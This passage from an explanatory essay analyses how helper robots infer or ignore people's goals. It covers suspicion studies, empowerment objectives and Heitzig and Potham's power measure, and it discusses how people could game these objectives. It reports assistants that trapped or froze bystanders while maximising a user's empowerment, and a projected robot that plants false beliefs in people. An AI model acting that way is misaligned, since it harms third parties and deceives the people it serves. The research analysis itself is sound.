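The observer in Cao and colleagues' experiment was told the true goal after every encounter, but a considerate agent may never learn it. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* that a successful deception may become apparent only after the deceiver has reached an unexpected goal, if at all.

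In the hall, the robot's decisions also distort what it sees. Suppose 240 people come through in the proportions above. Of these, 120 need the depot and step east, and 90 of the other 120 step east falsely. The robot opens the corridor for 140 of the 210 people who step east. Of those 140, 80 go on to the depot and 60 turn back to the gate. The robot blocks the other 70, of whom 40 needed the depot. If those 40 give up and leave by the gate, the robot can't distinguish them from people who stepped east falsely.

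The robot then sees only 80 of the 210 people reach the depot, or 38%, although 57% wanted to. If it took 38% as the share who wanted to, it would start blocking the corridor every time. Nobody could then reach the depot, so the robot could not discover its mistake. It can get the right answer by counting only the people for whom it left the corridor open, since 80 out of 140 is 57%. But to go on learning this way, it has to keep opening the corridor for some people, and it loses 7 points each time.

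Even if the robot recorded every destination correctly, it could not tell from those records how much the open corridor was worth. A woman who leaves by the gate may have a friend who needs the corridor. She may have been heading for the depot and changed her mind, or wanted a second way out in case of fire. Cao and colleagues' observer can mark each prediction right or wrong, but the robot can't mark its decisions that way because an unused corridor may still have been worth keeping open. If it treated every unused option as a sign of deception, it would stop protecting the options that people seldom need but would miss badly.

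The learning result therefore applies best to places such as a warehouse or an office, where a robot meets the same people every day and can see where they end up. Among strangers, the robot can learn at most how often people in general lie, not the habits of any one liar, and newcomers can copy whatever trick currently works.

### What suspicion does to honest people

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues measured how often people suspect a harmless agent. Thirty participants watched videos of robots moving boxes in a warehouse, robots moving around a hospital, and vehicles delivering chemicals. Participants knew some agents might be trying to steal boxes, sabotage medical scanners or assemble explosives. They could flag an agent as suspicious and then stop it, or mark it as safe. The table covers 430 trials.

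| Agent's behaviour | Flagged | Stopped | Marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes directly to a safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 52.9% |
| Goes directly to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 6% |
| Keeps breaking off towards random places | 88.4% | 79.1% | 11.6% |
| Keeps a safe and a dangerous goal equally likely | 84.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| Wanders about near a dangerous goal | 87.4% | 81.6% | 9.2% |

Participants stopped about one in eight harmless agents, even though these agents took the most efficient route available. They had some reason to be suspicious, since four out of five videos showed an agent on its way to do harm. They were more suspicious when the task was harder to follow, and they flagged harmless agents much more often in the chemical deliveries than in the hospital.

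All the agents in the other rows were heading for a dangerous goal, and participants stopped the ones that tried to hide it about as often as the ones that went there directly. The high figures in those rows therefore don't mean that people are good at detecting deceit. The disguise did delay detection. It took participants an average of 30 steps to flag the agents that kept breaking off, compared with 16 for agents that went directly to a dangerous goal.

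The study also did not include a harmless agent that wandered or took detours. An agent that is lost or stops to rest would probably attract more suspicion than one that goes straight to a safe goal. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggested that even a direct route can look like a trick to people who expect to be tricked.

If liars are uncommon, even a fairly good detector stops more honest people than liars. Suppose 1,000 people step east and 100 of them are lying. A robot that stopped 79.1% of liars and 12.6% of honest people would block the corridor for 79 liars and 113 people who need the depot. Blocking a liar saves the robot 7 points and takes 3 from the liar, a net gain of 4. Blocking an honest person saves the robot 7 points but takes 10 from that person, a net loss of 3. The gains total 316 points and the losses 339, so the robot would do slightly better to believe everyone.

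## Protection that does not depend on inferred goals

A person cannot mislead a robot about where she is going if the robot never tries to infer it. Goal-agnostic protection gives fixed weight to many possible goals, whatever route a person takes. Krakovna and colleagues' reward for future tasks has this form, although the tasks it protects are the robot's own. Researchers who have applied the idea to other people's options did so mainly because goals are hard to infer even from honest people, and resistance to deception is a by-product.

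### Counting the places someone can reach

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) train a helper to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. They measure choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after *n* steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps, so states it seldom reaches count for less. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next move, which is much easier to compute.

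In one test, a closed door separated the leader from an apple, and the helper could hold the door open by standing on a switch. The helper had no information about the apple, but it stood on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. It did nothing useful when it looked only a step or so ahead and discounted the future heavily.

In another test, the door was always open and the apple was in a dead end. A far-sighted helper stayed out of the way. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but gave weight to the leader's later choice stood in the entrance and blocked the leader from reaching the apple, because the leader would have few places to go once inside. The depot in the hall is also at the end of a narrow corridor, so a short-sighted robot like this might block the bystander and count it as help.

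The method did well in two harder games. In a foraging game that takes two agents to pick each apple, a helper rewarded only for how much immediate choice the leader had did about as well as one rewarded for the apples themselves. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's immediate choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes only when a pursuer catches it.

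These measures depend on how the leader behaves, though they don't require a guess about its goal. A woman who always walks straight towards the depot has an immediate choice of 0 bits, even in the middle of an open hall. If she tossed a coin to decide between north and east, she would have 1 bit. She could change the robot's estimate of her choice just by becoming more or less predictable.

### Influence that nobody wants

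Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. It doesn't depend on her habits because the maximum is over every way she might act. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes she can bring about, so someone who can bring about eight has 3 bits.

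Because the measure leaves out goals, it can reward useless influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot can connect her controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches.

| What her controls operate | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment | Goals she can reach |
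|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | None of 4 |
| Her goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.7 bits | All 4 |

She can have either seven switches, of which she can flip at most one at each step, or four goals, of which she can reach at most one, at one of three times. A robot that maximises empowerment would give her the switches.

### Helping one person by trapping another

A robot that expands one person's options may shrink someone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this in small grid worlds with an assistant, a user it is meant to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander can both reach their goals, and neither loses if the other succeeds. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal.

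In one grid, boxes trap the user in a corner. The assistant learned to push a box into a narrow hallway, trapping the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so increasingly often during training. Yang and colleagues tried four objectives: empowerment, a faster approximation of it, discrete choice and entropic choice. All four harmed the bystander in all four example grids.

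They then generated 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the goal and the key that each person has to pick up. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective largely solved this problem. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 harmful layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the assistant became worse at helping the user, whose reward fell significantly.

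The figure of 106 out of 110 doesn't measure how often this would happen in real buildings, because all the layouts share the same narrow hallway and start with the user trapped. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires such a bottleneck. But homes and hospitals have plenty of bottlenecks, and the corridor to the depot is also one. Someone who wanted protection from such an assistant would gain a lot by posing as its user and little by acting out a false goal.

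### Measuring the power of one person and of many

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) count goals instead of outcomes and limit how far one person can lose out for the sake of others. Their robot has a list of possible goals for each person and a model of how that person would pursue each one, but it does not estimate which goal the person actually has.

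For each goal g, the robot calculates C(g), the discounted probability that she would reach g if she were trying to. Her individual power is

I = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, if she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and she has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and she has 0 bits.

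If the gate and the depot are the only goals on the list and discounting is negligible, the bystander in the hall has 1 bit while the corridor is open and 0 bits when the robot blocks it. A goal she can't reach adds zero to the sum, so the vault that nobody can open, which stopped the worst-case formula from protecting anyone, would have no effect here.

To combine everyone's power into one number, Heitzig and Potham use

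P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people h, of 2^(−ξ × I(h))

Each person's term in the sum shrinks as her power grows, so the robot raises P most by helping people with little power. The inequality parameter ξ, which must be positive, sets how strongly the robot favours them.

Suppose ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each. Every term is 2^(−2), or ¼, so the sum is 1. If one person drops to 0 bits, her term becomes 1. The other three terms can shrink but never reach zero, so the sum now exceeds 1 and P has fallen, however much the others have gained. In general, if one person and *k* others start with 1 bit each, and *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, then removing that person's bit lowers P no matter how much the others gain.

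| ξ | Number of others whose gains can't make up for one person's last bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |

With ξ at 2, a fourth person changes the result. The robot would accept the loss of one person's last bit if four others each went from 1 bit to more than 2, that is, from two certain options to more than four. Yang and colleagues' joint objective adds up the bits directly, so it has no such safeguard and would allow one person to lose her last bit whenever the other gained even slightly more than one.

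The evidence for this objective is still mostly theoretical. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version in a grid world where a locked door kept one person from her goal. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The grid had only one person, so the test provides no evidence about ξ.

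In 1,000 simulated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a score based on individual power. The two measures ranked situations similarly but far from identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

They also prove that individual power sets a minimum on how much a person's completed route reveals about her goal. If she has two equally likely goals and can reach either one 90% of the time, her route must reveal at least 0.53 of the 1 bit an observer needs to identify her goal. Even a deceptive route to the gate meets this minimum, because it ends at the gate. But the corridor robot has to choose its position before she arrives, so the guarantee doesn't help it.

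Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make binding commitments when it can, because people reach their goals more reliably if they know how it will react. Such a commitment would have helped the wary robot that could trust only some of the people who stepped east. But they also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and how those others behave.

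### The corridor with fixed weights

Heitzig and Potham's robot has no job of its own, so it would have no reason to stand in the corridor, but the robot in the hall loses 7 points by staying out. We can test goal-agnostic protection in the hall by keeping the earlier payoffs and replacing the posterior with a fixed weight of one half on each goal. The robot then always expects an open corridor to save the bystander 6.5 points, as it did when she walked straight north. This is less than 7, so it always blocks the corridor. Her route can't change that decision, so if she is going to the gate, she has no reason to take two extra steps. But if she needs the depot, she loses 10 points and can't prevent it by walking a different way.

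Whether fixed weights are better than inferring goals from people's routes depends on how many people need the depot and how many lie. If *d* is the share who need it, fixed weights produce an average loss of 10*d* + 3(1 − *d*) for the robot and bystander together. If the robot infers goals naively and every gate-goer lies, the average loss is 7 + 2(1 − *d*), because the robot always opens the corridor and each liar takes two extra steps. Naive inference then produces a lower average loss than fixed weights only when *d* is above 2/3.

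| Share who need the depot | Fixed equal weights | Inference, nobody lies | Inference, every gate-goer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.75 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 2/3 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 9/10 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

These figures assume that depot-goers know to step east early. When half of the people need the depot, naive inference does better than fixed weights if fewer than half of the gate-goers lie. Fixed weights are therefore a poor choice for a robot that mostly meets honest people.

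The weights don't have to be equal. If the designers knew that nine people in ten needed the depot and weighted it accordingly, the robot would always leave the corridor open. The average loss would be 7, which is lower than when the robot infers goals and every gate-goer deceives it, and nobody would have a reason to deceive the robot. But the designers couldn't estimate the nine-in-ten figure from people's early steps, because gate-goers could inflate it by stepping east.

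Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure as a limit on a robot that has another task. One version forbids any action that would lower people's combined power in the long run. Blocking the corridor would take the bystander's only bit, so if that counted as a long-run reduction, the robot would always have to stay out. With half of the people needing the depot, the average loss would be 7, compared with 6.5 if the robot always blocked. The robot would bear the whole loss, and people going to the depot would bear none.

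So a goal-agnostic robot can be generous or strict, but it can't be generous to the depot-goer and strict with the gate-goer.

### What people could still fake

Fixed weights remove any reason to act out a false goal or hide a real one. Heitzig and Potham's measure also removes any reason to exaggerate the stakes, because C(g) can't exceed 1 however badly someone wants to reach g. The drawback is that a trip to fetch urgent medicine counts for no more than a trip to look at the view.

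Judging from the formulas, three other kinds of manipulation still seem possible. None of these papers tests people who try to exploit the measure.

A person could still mislead the robot by feigning weakness, because the robot needs to know what she is able to do. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it might estimate how rationally she acts by observing her. Suppose a woman can reliably reach four goals and a man can reach two, and the robot can double the number for one of them. With ξ at 1, it would help the man, because his term would fall from ½ to ¼ while hers would fall only from ¼ to ⅛. But if she fumbled until the robot believed she reached each goal only half the time, her sum would be 4 × (½)² = 1 and she would appear to have 0 bits. Helping her would then reduce her term from 1 to ½, so the robot would help her instead.

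She would have to keep fumbling, and seeming incompetent might also get her fewer options, a risk she doesn't run by pretending to be headed for the depot. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options to offer someone is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks the best one. With ζ at 2, someone with a β of 3 would get about 19 options, and someone with a β of 2 about 6.

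Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals is open to errors and manipulation, partly because some goals have more variations than others. In the hall, someone could lie without taking any extra steps by listing the depot's office and its loading bay as separate goals. If the three entries had equal weights, the robot would expect an open corridor to save (10 + 10 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 7.7 points, and would always leave it open.

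To avoid a separate list, they propose making every state in the robot's model a possible goal. The hall, corridor and depot contain 29 cells, and blocking the mouth of the corridor puts four of them out of reach. The bystander's power would fall from log₂ 29 to log₂ 25, a loss of only 0.21 bits instead of 1. Dividing the corridor into smaller cells would increase the loss, so whoever draws the map would have the influence previously held by whoever wrote the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how optimizing this kind of objective can exploit the choice of its goals, so the distortion need not come from a bystander.

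**Who counts as a separate person.** The formula for P has one term per person, so a person can gain from an extra identity. Suppose a woman and a man each have 1 bit that depends on their own door, and the robot has to block one of the doors. The two choices score equally. If the woman gets the robot to count her delivery drone as another person who needs her door, blocking her door would leave two people with 0 bits, while blocking the man's would leave only one. The robot would then block the man's door at any value of ξ. Heitzig and Potham expect the question of who counts as human to arise in very large settings, but a false identity could matter even in a room with two people.

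### Updating slowly

Heitzig and Potham describe a middle ground between ignoring people's goals and trying to infer them. The robot would start with no idea of a person's goal and update its probabilities as it watched her, and these probabilities would replace the equal weights in the sum. Designers could adjust how quickly it learned and forgot. They don't give a formula for this.

One simple way to slow the learning is to raise the likelihood of the observed behaviour to a power between 0 and 1. At 0, the robot has fixed weights. At 1, it has an ordinary goal recognizer. With equal priors and a power of 0.1, the simplified formula gives

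odds of the depot = e^(0.1 × (progress towards the depot − progress towards the gate))

Each step east in the hall adds 2 to the difference in progress, and each step north adds nothing.

| Steps east | Ordinary posterior of the depot | Slowed posterior | Points the robot expects to save | Extra steps for a gate-goer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 6.8 | 2 |
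| 2 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 7.2 | 4 |

The robot loses 7 points by leaving the corridor open, so it now leaves it open only for someone who has taken two steps east. An honest depot-goer has to take those steps anyway. A gate-goer who took them would lose 4 points to gain 3, so she stays honest unless she minds walking less than most people do.

This works well only if the robot can wait until the sixth step, because most of the depot-goer's shortest routes don't include both steps east by the third step. The average loss would then be the same as for the robot that waited to see who reached the northeast corner.

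With two goals and equal priors, slowing the updates is equivalent to requiring a higher ordinary posterior. A slowed posterior of 4/7 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.95, the stricter threshold at which the gate-goer's lie was no longer worthwhile. Slow updating has the advantage of making caution part of the robot's beliefs, so the robot has no reason to relax the rule when it compares gains and losses as usual.

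However, the settings have to be fairly precise. With equal priors, the power must lie between about 0.07 and 0.14. Below that range, the robot doesn't open the corridor even after two steps east, and above it, the robot opens the corridor after only one. The priors matter just as much. With the power at 0.1, a robot that started with a probability of 0.55 for the depot would open the corridor after one step east, and the gate-goer could again lose 2 points to gain 3. If the robot started at 0.45, it would still block an honest depot-goer who had reached the corner.

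How quickly the robot forgets would matter if it met the same person repeatedly. Suppose it kept its probabilities from one visit to the next but stopped watching once it had chosen its position. Someone heading for the gate could take one step east on each of two visits, adding four steps in all, and the robot would leave the corridor open on the second. On later visits she could walk straight north until the robot had chosen its position, and it would still leave the corridor open. If it forgot between visits, she would have to take four extra steps every time.
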